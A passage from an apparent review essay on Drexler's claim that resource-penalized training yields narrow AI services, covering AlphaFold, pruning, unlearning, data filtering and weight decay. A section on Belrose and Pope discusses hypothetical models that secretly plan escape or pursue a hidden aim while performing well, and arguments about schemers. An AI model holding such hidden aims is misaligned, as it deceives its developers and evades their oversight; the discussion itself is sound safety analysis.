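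Janus's view is less reassuring than it may sound, because a model that is good enough at prediction can produce a character with any goal, including one that plans over many years. To predict a general's memoirs accurately, a model must in some way represent the general's campaign, even though each token is scored immediately. Limiting what counts toward the score therefore does not limit what the model has to represent to score well. Once people use the model, each token it produces becomes part of the text it continues, so a series of short predictions can add up to a long plan. Wei Dai's point about bounded planners applies here too.

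In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that training on human writing can push a model to become more capable than the people who wrote it, though people often assume otherwise. Predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it, so the loss keeps rewarding improvement long after the model has become as capable as the writer. A scientist writing a paper can run the experiment and type in the result, whereas the model has to predict the result from the description of the method. Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a page that gives a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from some text, followed by the text itself. Anyone with the text can easily produce such a page, but predicting the text from the hash means reversing the scrambling, which is practically impossible.

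This shows that the task doesn't limit a model to human ability. Training still may not produce a model that can make such predictions, and for the hash it almost certainly won't. The detective calculation suggests that this is because the gains from the hardest predictions are tiny and come late.

Next-token prediction limits what affects the score, but puts practically no limit on which abilities can help raise it. Drexler's argument about resources and influence depends only on the first limit. His claim that a focused system will lack abilities far from its task also depends on a limit on which abilities help, and predicting general text doesn't impose one. The pretraining evidence shows little sign that models acquire unbounded aims, but researchers would need to look for such aims directly.

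### From translation to a humanoid robot

Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Models of this kind can also translate reasonably well, so one system now has nearly the same pair of abilities that Drexler used as an example of competencies that would stay separate.

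Critics of Drexler's argument see this as the expected result of optimizing hard for a narrow score. Training on text built procedures for tracking objects, following instructions and adapting to new situations, because all of these help to predict text. The same procedures turned out to be useful for controlling a robot. Drexler's argument from missing information hardly applies here, because people have written an enormous amount about movement, space and machines, and a model can receive the rest in its prompt. In 2019, though, it was reasonable to think that a language system would lack the information for such work.

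Drexler can reasonably reply that GPT-6.2 Astra isn't an efficient translation system. Its developers wanted a general model, trained it on very broad data, and had no reason to remove abilities unrelated to translation. They also trained it further after pretraining, so the humanoid result can't show what next-token prediction achieves alone. Read strictly, the 2019 prediction concerns a system optimized for translation with a penalty for using resources, and the test didn't include such a system. The model also failed in 39 episodes, and it controlled the robot because someone asked it to.

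The critics are right that optimizing a simple, bounded score can produce broad abilities, including ones nobody chose, and that stronger optimization can extend them. This weakens Drexler's position, because the system people actually use for translation may have many other abilities. But he is right that the breadth depended on the data, as the Wikipedia-only networks suggest, and that a model can acquire broad abilities without pursuing anything in the world. Pretraining offers very little support for the critics' further claim that strong optimization also gives such a system an objective of its own.

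A fair test of the 2019 prediction would train a network only on pairs of sentences, penalize it for every parameter, and optimize it until it translated as well as the general models do. If it then failed all ten of the humanoid tasks, it would be the narrow translator Drexler predicted. If it could not match the general models without growing to roughly their size and breadth, the result would favor the critics, because competitive translation would require general machinery.

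## Attempts to build capable systems that are narrow

Existing work tests parts of Drexler's prediction. Some developers have built strong specialist systems from data in a single field, while others have cut down a general model or left a subject out of its training. Such a system supports the prediction only if it is good at its task and can't do much else. Researchers measure performance on the task far more often than they measure what else the system can do.

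### A specialist in protein structure

AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is probably the deployed system that best fits Drexler's description. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and determining one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, which introduced AlphaFold 2 in 2021, put the number of known structures at around 100,000, compared with billions of known protein sequences. In a blind test called CASP14, AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results in most cases. Its public database now holds more than 241 million predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*.

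AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence, along with related sequences from other organisms, and predicts the protein's structure. It never receives a sentence or a street map, so Drexler's argument from missing information is enough to explain why it can't translate or plan a route, without also assuming a penalty on unused abilities.

AlphaFold2's abilities extend somewhat past its task. The 2021 models learned from single chains, but Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson (2022), in *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2*, gave AlphaFold2 pairs of different chains and got acceptable predictions of the combined structure for 63% of them. *AF2Complex predicts direct physical interactions in multimeric proteins with deep learning* suggests that this might work because the forces that fold one chain also hold two chains together. Some proteins that are separate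 in bacteria are also fused into one long chain in more complex organisms.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, present evidence that AlphaFold learned an approximate energy function, a rule for how physically stable a structure is. They used it to rank candidate structures from other sources. Such a function would be general, though only within molecular physics. Other findings suggest that AlphaFold learned the physics unevenly. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predicted structures can stay the same under mutations that should physically change them. The review *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* describes the 2021 models as having limited accuracy on protein complexes, regions without a fixed shape, and proteins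 bound to other molecules.

These extra abilities are all close to the task, and they seem to come from components that the task already needed. The keep-or-drop inequality allows for this. DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with a wider range of training data so that it could also model DNA, RNA and small molecules, which means the developers chose most of the added breadth.

AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be the best in the world at a valuable task. But protein structure prediction is unusually well suited to narrow systems because it has a compact input, many solved examples and a score that anyone can compute, all of which project management and legal advice lack.

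### When narrow training fails

In most fields, the strongest systems are general, and developers who want a specialist usually train a general model further. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark investigated why in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). They found a task that networks could learn only if they were also trained on other tasks. They also cite Drexler's 2019 report to explain why narrow systems might be safer.

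The task is to compute parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input has some control bits followed by a string of task bits. Each control bit stands for a fixed group of task bits scattered through the string, and the network has to learn which ones. The correct answer is the parity of the group whose control bit is on, or of all the groups together if several control bits are on.

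Suppose three groups of bits contain 100, 110 and 111. With only the first control bit on, the answer is odd, because the first group contains a single 1. With all three on, the answer is even, because the groups contain six 1s in total. A network can find the second answer by counting the 1s in all nine bits or by combining the parities of the groups, since odd, even and odd make even. Michaud and colleagues call the single-group problems atomic and the combined ones composite.

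The main experiment used 64 task bits and four groups of four, so the composite task was to find the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the composite task and the four atomic tasks. Of these, 27 learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples, although only one example in five was composite.

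This is because partial progress on parity doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits but ignores the last is right half the time, no better than guessing, so its score gives almost no hint that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The atomic tasks let a network solve four small problems first, and it then has to combine only four values to solve the composite task.

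The effect of depth supports this account. A network with two hidden layers can compute the group parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task from the mixture, and they learned it more slowly. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help, with 16 of 40 succeeding. But the mixture helped even these shallow networks, so combining earlier results can't be the whole explanation.

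Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong such effects are in real fields. They note that in many domains developers can train a specialist on that domain's data alone. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large body of text. Parity is also an extreme case because real tasks usually give partial credit. A translator that gets most of a sentence right scores better than one that guesses.

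The experiment only partly undermines the idea that a narrow service needs only narrow training, because the extra training that helped was on parts of the task itself. Similarly, a model for tax law might need to learn arithmetic and ordinary English first, but that is no reason to teach it virology. Still, the successful networks could also do four things that a client interested only in the composite task had not asked for. If training sometimes requires such breadth, developers who want a narrow service have to remove it afterwards.

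### Cutting down a general network

One way to remove abilities from a trained network is pruning, or deleting neurons or other components. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether it is easy in practice, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three atomic tasks and their composite. They then tried to keep the ability to do the first composite task and remove the ability to do the second.

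The researchers measured how much deleting each neuron changed the network's error on the wanted task, and deleted the least important neurons first. They then briefly retrained the network on that task to repair the damage. Even after pruning as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could often recover some of the unwanted skill with a little training. The two skills shared neurons, and the amount of overlap varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

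A penalty called group lasso worked much better. Michaud and colleagues continued training the network, on the wanted task only, to minimize

loss + λ × Σ over neurons of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the sum. A plain penalty on squared weights pushes a weight less as it approaches zero, which tends to leave many small weights in place. With the square root, the pressure on a whole neuron stays constant however small its weights get, so the weights of a neuron that contributes too little go to zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network further than before, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

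This is a small working example of Drexler's argument. The objective penalized components, and the second skill no longer helped on the data, so optimization removed it. But the researchers had to add the penalty deliberately, and they applied it only after broad training had finished.

They also tested pruning on more natural tasks. The first was recognizing even handwritten digits, starting from a network that could recognize all ten digits. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Each small network had to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning needed less data than the other methods for a given network size, and only pruning could reliably produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

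The second task was predicting the next token in Python code. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and then retraining it on Python produced a better specialist for a given size and amount of data than training from scratch. It also did better than distilling a larger Llama model. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and it was less efficient overall than pruning and retraining alone.

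It hardly mattered which parts of the language model the researchers deleted. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers, choosing either the least important parts or random ones. After the same amount of retraining, the first model matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and the second reached 1.301. Their method found no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep.

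Michaud and colleagues didn't test what their pruned digit and Python models could still do outside the chosen task, and they list this as a limitation. Their experiments therefore show that developers can make a specialized model small, but not that the model's abilities are limited to its specialty.

*ShortOPD* (2026) offers some evidence on that point, although its goal was to restore all of a compressed model's skills. A compressed version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Chinese language model, relearned from prompts in mathematics, code and general instructions. When the researchers left out the code prompts but kept the total amount of training the same, the model's scores on two programming tests collapsed to 0.61% and 2.33%. Heavy compression can evidently destroy a skill that later training doesn't cover. Leaving out code also hurt the model's performance in mathematics, as did leaving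 out general instructions.

### Abilities that tests don't reveal

A score near zero still doesn't show that an ability is gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) with two small language models. One learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other from only the English. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

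A test of behavior would have found no difference between the formerly bilingual model and the English-only model. But when Lee and colleagues trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept something useful in its parameters. A third network, which they started from random values and trained to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The experiment gave the same result with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

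This is one of the most useful results for the dispute over AI services because it shows that optimizing a system's outputs very thoroughly can determine what the system does without determining what it could easily come to do. The random student also resembles the rebuilt systems in Drexler's 2015 memo.

Lee and colleagues turned the finding into a method. Standard unlearning techniques suppress an ability using a small set of examples, but a little further training usually restores it. If developers instead distill the suppressed model into a fresh network, the desired behavior carries over and the hidden ability mostly does not. A variant that needs less computing shrinks the suppressed model's parameters partway toward zero, adds random noise, and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this variant resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch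 on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much computing as the retraining.

On a larger model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the variant made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

These results complicate the case for pruning. Pruning produces a good specialist with less compute because it starts from parameters that already encode many abilities, but for the same reason it may leave in abilities the client doesn't want. Training a fresh network takes more compute but gives better grounds for believing that an ability is absent.

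### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also prevent a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered some models' data to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed between 8 and 9% of documents in the main stage of training.

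The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but far worse on questions about the removed subject. Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, over 10,000 steps, the models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

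But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it well. They lacked the facts but still had the general ability to read a technical text and draw conclusions from it. So a model that can search the web may recover much of what the filter removed, and Drexler's argument from missing information holds only as long as the model can't get that information elsewhere.

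Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents produced a gap of about 30 times. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and wrote in one answer that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It lost a little ability in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

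The gap grew as the models got larger, which is encouraging for Drexler's side because more optimization on the permitted text did not bring the medical ability back. The models tested were much smaller than the largest models, though. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through, or from a prompt. They note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

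A subject is also easier to filter out of training data than a skill. Medicine, for example, has its own vocabulary, which a classifier can recognize. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of filtering out dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking computer systems and defending them. It also raises the question of whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that are each harmless on their own. Planning is even harder to filter out because it has no vocabulary of its own and examples of it appear in recipes, novels and engineering manuals.

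### Building models in removable parts

Some researchers deliberately train models to keep skills separate. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of a network for an unwanted subject. Text that a classifier assigns to that subject updates only the reserved part. When the network trains on text that is clearly about something else, the researchers switch the reserved part off so that the rest learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can update the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

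The method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does, because an unlabeled example of the unwanted subject still mostly changes the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring normal performance on biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning technique. Recovery after strict filtering also took 92 million, but the filtering had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science too. The method made training about 6% less efficient.

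In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) set out to build a general model from which people could extract a specialist. They used a mixture of experts, a network with many small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which are active for each token. In ordinary mixtures of experts, the experts tend to specialize in things like prepositions or proper names, so a text on any subject uses nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues restricted all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts came to specialize in subjects such as health and US politics, even though nobody had labeled the documents by subject.

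With only a quarter of its experts, chosen to suit the subject of the test, the model lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, and with an eighth it lost about 3. An ordinary model with the same architecture and training data lost about 10 and 15 points with the same cuts. The complete modular model did about as well as the ordinary one, though slightly worse on several tests. Its subsets also matched or beat models of the same size that Wang and colleagues had trained from scratch, so, as with the Python specialist, cutting down a broad model worked better than training a small one.

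The ordinary model in this comparison was optimized just as much, on the same text, but did not become separable. The modular model did because its developers trained it to be. With group lasso, filtering and Shilov's reserved parameters, too, narrowness came from something developers added to the objective or removed from the data, rather than from optimizing harder for the original score. This is consistent with Drexler's argument, since he said the objective had to include costs. It is much less consistent with the hope that competition to perform well will produce narrow services without anyone trying to make them narrow.

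How far such methods can go depends on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model may be a large collection of separate, task-specific mechanisms, in which case developers should be able to transfer the relevant ones into a small specialist that is just as good. Or its intelligence may come mostly from a single unified algorithm that it applies to everything. An equally strong specialist would then need the same algorithm, and even if developers withheld facts about virology or medicine, it could still work with those facts once somebody supplied them. The subject-specific experts in Wang's model fit the first possibility, while the second fits the filtered models that could use a passage on a subject they had not been trained on.

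## Whether training penalizes machinery the task does not need

Drexler's argument holds only if optimization penalizes unused abilities. In the 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report, he says that pressures on model capacity, training time and execution cost would exclude them. The group-lasso experiments showed that researchers can remove an unused skill by adding a penalty for that purpose. Ordinary training has weaker and less direct penalties, and some of them favor general machinery.

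### The fixed cost of a forward pass

In a dense network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications in each forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). The number is the same whether the weights (the parameters that connect neurons) encode Finnish grammar, encode a route planner or are just random numbers. On most hardware, multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by 0.7. A route planner inside a dense translator therefore doesn't increase the computation per sentence, and deleting it doesn't reduce that computation unless developers also make the network smaller.

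In the keep-or-drop inequality, the planner's extra compute is then zero, so even a very high price on computing will not remove it.

Gradient descent doesn't remove an idle planner either, because it changes a weight only if a small change to that weight would change the loss. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their combined input is positive. Suppose a group of these neurons responds only to street maps, and no training sentence comes close to activating them. Slightly altering their weights has no effect on any translation, so their gradient is exactly zero. If the same neurons also responded to the word "left" and garbled the output, gradient descent would weaken them because they would increase the loss.

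Larger networks cost developers more money, but developers mostly act on that cost outside gradient descent. For example, they might train translators with one, two and four billion parameters and release the smallest that is good enough. Drexler describes this kind of selection, but it limits only the network's total size, not what its parameters compute. Even in a mixture of experts, developers usually fix in advance how many experts run.

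Gradient descent does not build a route planner if planning routes never lowers the loss, so a network trained only on sentences and their translations will probably never have one, except as a by-product of something useful. Penalties on unneeded machinery matter more when the model already contains it, as when developers turn a general model into a translation service.

### How weight decay removes idle weights

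The main penalty in ordinary training is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that developers of large networks usually shrink the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The update is

w ← (1 − ηλ) × w − η × g

where w is the weight, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Here λ is the strength of the decay, not the price of computing. If a weight receives no gradient, only the first term acts on it, and after t steps the fraction left is

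(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ e^(−ηλt)

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an idle weight loses 0.003% of its value per step. It falls to half its original value after about 23,000 steps and to about 5% after 100,000.

An ability the task does not use can fade much faster than its individual weights shrink. Varma, Shah and colleagues point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that multiplying all the weights in a simple network by c multiplies its output by c once for every layer. If a route planner runs through three layers and each of its weights has shrunk to 5% of its original size, its output has shrunk to about 1/8,000 of its original size.

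Weights that the task uses shrink too, but the gradient keeps restoring them. Suppose the best value for some weight is 1, and moving away from it adds ½k(w − 1)² to the loss, so that k measures how much the weight matters. Under plain gradient descent, the two forces balance at

w = k / (k + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a weight with k = 0.9 settles at 0.9, and one with k = 0.1 settles at 0.5. A weight with k = 0 eventually disappears. This is the closest ordinary training comes to the pressure Drexler describes.

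A weight survives if it helps with any of the training data. Suppose the translator and the route planner share a procedure for keeping track of where things are. Sentences such as "she put the box behind the door" keep that procedure in place, and it incurs no extra penalty for also being useful in planning routes. Weight decay removes only the parts that the planner doesn't share with the translator. If most of the planner is shared, a little training on routes could restore the planner.

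The decay is also slow. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the same 100,000 steps, idle weights keep about 22% of their value instead of 5%. Developers often use far fewer steps to specialize an existing model. After 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with the same λ, an idle weight keeps 99.8% of its value. By then the model may produce only translations, but weight decay will have removed almost none of its other abilities.

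### When the general solution has the smallest weights

Weight decay also affects how a network performs the task itself. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates this with a model that has only two weights and predicts

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model learned from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, which any two weights that add up to 2 will fit. Starting from −1 and 1, the weights quickly reached about 0 and 2, which would give 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moved them to about 1 and 1, which give the correct answer, 8. This reduced the sum of the squared weights from about 4 to about 2, the smallest total that fits the example.

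The model learned to add because addition happened to be the solution with the smallest weights. If the intended rule had been "double the second number", the correct weights would have been 0 and 2, and weight decay would have pushed the model away from them.

Something similar happens in larger networks. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then learns to answer the new ones correctly after much more training. Researchers often study grokking with addition on a 113-hour clock, where 60 + 70 = 17.

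Varma and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two internal mechanisms (circuits), one that stores the answers and one that computes them. The loss falls as the network assigns higher probability to the correct answers, which takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. Training therefore eventually favors the circuit that produces the same probabilities with smaller weights. The weight needed to store answers grows with the number of sums, while the weight needed to compute them stays the same.

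Suppose memorizing each sum takes 1 unit of squared weight and the general procedure takes 1,500 units in total. Memorizing then takes a third as much squared weight as the general procedure for 500 sums, but four times as much for 6,000. Even with 6,000 sums, the network memorizes first because the general procedure takes longer to learn.

This explanation predicts that the process can run backward. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on only some of them. When that subset was smaller than a critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the critical size. In a separate experiment, they trained 200 new networks on slightly more sums than the threshold they had estimated, and at least six ended up partway between memorizing and generalizing.

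The same penalty can thus support either side's prediction about AI services, depending on how varied the training data is. It favors a general procedure over stored answers when the data is varied, but when there are only a few cases it favors stored answers and can even destroy a general procedure the network already has. This is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which variety determined how much internal search was worthwhile, although a procedure for adding numbers is not a search and has no aim.

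Varma and colleagues also mention research in which networks trained without weight decay first learned in context but later came to rely on answers stored in their weights. With weight decay, in-context learning stayed strong. Varma and colleagues suspect that this, too, is because the general mechanism can work with smaller weights. If so, weight decay preserved the networks' ability to learn new tasks, even though such a penalty might be expected to make a system narrower.

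### Whether small weights cause generality

Recent experiments confirm that weight decay often matters for grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, for a 31-hour clock and a standard training algorithm, all runs with moderate weight decay learned the general solution, and none without it did so in 15,000 passes through the data. With still more weight decay, the networks couldn't even fit their training examples. The results in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) are also consistent with weight decay being a main driver.

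But a network can generalize without small weights. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a network on a 113-hour clock and used its outputs to help teach a second network a 107-hour clock. The second network saw only 20% of the possible sums, too few for it to generalize without the teacher. With the teacher, it generalized even without weight decay, and its weights grew. Because the teacher had already found a general solution, this is weaker evidence about how networks find one on their own. Among networks trained on 30% of the sums without a teacher, only those with weight decay generalized within 15,000 steps.

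Weight decay may also work for a different reason. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the weights it changes. An update of 0.1 changes a weight of 1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a hundredth, so shrinking the weights makes a network easier to change. In the experiments, networks generalized quickly and consistently when the researchers kept rescaling the weights to their original overall size. If this explanation is right, weight decay helps a network stop relying on memorized answers even if general solutions don't need smaller weights.

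The solution with the smallest weights also does not always generalize. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes a setting in which that solution only memorizes the training data. Similarly, weight decay would spoil the two-weight model if the rule were "double the second number".

In theory, the link between small weights and simple procedures can be very close. Vendrov had doubted that penalties on large parameters do much to favor short descriptions. Musat proves that they can in looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can run for as long as a problem requires. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes some function, then for large K the smallest weights that compute it have a total size proportional to

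K / log₂ K

This proof gives some support to the claim that, in such networks, a penalty on weights favors a short maze solver over a long stored path. But it covers only the best possible weights and does not show that training finds them.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a bias toward simplicity that requires no penalty. They cite a proof that an unusually large share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random search among the settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these simpler functions. They consider it an open question whether this bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

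### Competition for capacity

Varma and colleagues list limited capacity and interference between circuits among the constraints their explanation leaves out. These can make an unused ability worsen performance even without a penalty on weights, because networks often use the same neurons to represent several features, which are properties of the input such as whether a word is a verb.

Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own pattern of activity across both. Each pattern can be drawn as an arrow, with one neuron's activity as the horizontal coordinate and the other's as the vertical, and three evenly spaced arrows are 120 degrees apart. Reading off one feature then picks up −0.5 times the strength of any other feature present, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The network can still perform well if the features rarely occur together.

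Suppose the third feature represents street names, and developers continue training on text that contains none. The other two features interfere less with each other when their arrows are at a right angle, so gradient descent will tend to move them there. If both move equally, each ends up 135 degrees from the street-name arrow, and their interference with street names grows from −0.5 to −0.71. Street names are now harder to read, although nothing in the objective penalized them. The network still represents the feature, and further training could make it easier to read again.

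Singh and colleagues observed a more drastic version when they took a network that had learned the 113-hour clock and trained it on the 107-hour clock. It lost the first skill almost at once. When training also used the outputs of a teacher network, the new network learned the second clock and kept nearly perfect accuracy on the first. There was therefore room for both skills, and the first was lost only because the new training changed weights it used. The experiments with Korean showed that such a loss of performance can leave much of the old machinery in place.

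Competition can also concentrate a task in fewer neurons. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill et al., 2023) studied networks that learned to compute parity. Early in training, a large set of neurons controlled the answers and generalized poorly. Then the weights of a small group grew rapidly, and that group took control while the weights of the others slowly decayed. This resembles Drexler's image of optimization stripping a system down to what it needs, though the more general solution was the one that remained.

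Competition for capacity removes more unneeded machinery when the network has little capacity to spare. A small network has to reuse neurons, while a large one may have enough capacity for old machinery to remain. A model that predicts all kinds of text probably has little spare capacity, but nearly all of its abilities help with prediction at least sometimes.

### Belrose and Pope on hidden purposes

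In the essay *AI is easy to control*, AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply a similar argument to goals. They argue that if an AI system were secretly plotting against people, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance.

Belrose defended the argument in a comment on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, a critical response. She said the argument does not depend on AI resembling a language model, and applies whenever developers directly update a system's circuitry with a "white-box" optimizer, one with access to every parameter. One objection in the response was that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how anyone could know that it doesn't.

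The argument is strongest for a plot that takes up capacity during training without helping with the task. Suppose a translation model uses some of its neurons to plan an escape while it works on each sentence. Those neurons are active, so changing them can change the translations. If a series of small changes would turn them into better translation machinery, gradient descent is likely to make those changes.

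A plot that is inactive throughout training is harder to remove. Access to every parameter makes it possible to calculate how the loss changes with each one, but for an inactive plot that change is zero. Only weight decay and changes to shared neurons would affect the plot, and neither may have much effect in a short training run.

Critics of Belrose and Pope have a stronger reply, which concerns a capable system that performs well because of a hidden aim. For example, a translation system might aim to be installed on as many computers as possible and work out that producing excellent translations is the best way to achieve this. Weakening that aim would make its translations worse. Replacing it with a different aim that leads to the same translations wouldn't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't favor the replacement. Further training can make the system better at translating and planning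 without changing its aim.

Weight decay could still act on such a system, because a translator that just translates well needs no weights for the hidden aim or for working out how translation serves it. But if the task already requires general reasoning, the system can use the same reasoning for its hidden aim, and the aim may take very few extra weights. Weight decay can also remove the aim only if a series of small changes leads from one system to the other without making the translations much worse along the way. If weight decay does affect which aim a system has, it favors one that takes little weight to represent, which may not be the one developers intended.

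The critics' reply applies only to a system that can already work out what its developers reward. A system early in training cannot do this, so an aim that conflicts with the task will often make its outputs worse, and training will change the system. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore more convincing for early training and weak systems than for a highly capable system that already has a hidden aim. Whether such an aim could form is a separate question.

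Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a common reason for expecting training to produce schemers. This counting argument, much like Hubinger and colleagues' argument about unintended objectives, holds that schemers outnumber benign systems because a schemer could have almost any goal. Grokking gives some support to their skepticism, since training often finds the function that adds, even though many other functions fit the training sums. But training does this when the data and penalties favor that function, and nobody has measured a comparable advantage for benign goals.

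### Knowledge, machinery and goals

Whether these pressures remove a piece of machinery depends on what it does on the training data and whether it has its own weights. The table applies this to a general model that developers train further for translation.

| What the translator has | Effect of the loss | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Street names that never occur in its texts | No direct effect | Slowly removes the weights that only they use |
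| A separate route planner | No direct effect | Slowly removes the weights that only it uses |
| General reasoning that improves translations | Strengthens it | Keeps it, and may favor it over stored answers |
| A goal that is inactive during training | No direct effect | Slowly removes the weights that only it uses |
| A hidden goal that leads to good translations | Keeps it | Little effect if it needs few weights of its own |

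Knowledge is the easiest of these to remove, but only if the training data almost never use it. With the earlier settings of η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, weight decay removes about 3% of a weight every 1,000 steps. A fact that comes up once in 1,000 steps survives if that occurrence restores the 3%. If it comes up once in 100,000 steps, that occurrence has to restore about 95%. Training on broad text therefore preserves many facts that any particular client would consider useless.

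General machinery is harder to remove because the task needs much of it. If a reasoning procedure helps with one sentence in a hundred, training updates it regularly, and those updates also preserve its usefulness for law, chemistry and planning. To remove it, developers would have to supply the reasoning from outside the model or choose a task that does not need it.

Developers can strengthen weight decay, but that also shrinks useful weights. By the earlier formula, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce a useful weight with k = 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.5, and the translations would get worse. The higher setting in *Grokking Can Be Steered* left networks unable to learn even the sums they were training on. A hidden goal that relies on the same reasoning as the task would be one of the last things a stronger penalty removed, because the penalty would have to damage the translations first.

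## Whether speed pressure suppresses internal search

Weight decay can preserve a general procedure because it penalizes large weights, not long running times. Search can be described compactly but takes many steps to run, while stored answers and heuristics take up a lot of space but run quickly. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesized that penalizing description length favors learned optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavors them. Under time pressure, training would do more of the computation in advance and leave less for the trained system to do.

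If so, Drexler's resource penalties pull in two directions, because he wants developers to penalize both size and computing.

### The price of a step

In the earlier maze example, storing a path of 10,000 turns took 10,000 bits and a general maze solver took 2,400. Suppose the system can read out the stored path in 10,000 steps, while the solver explores so many dead ends that it needs 300,000. If each bit costs 1 point and each step costs p points, the totals are

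stored path: 10,000 + 10,000p

solver: 2,400 + 300,000p

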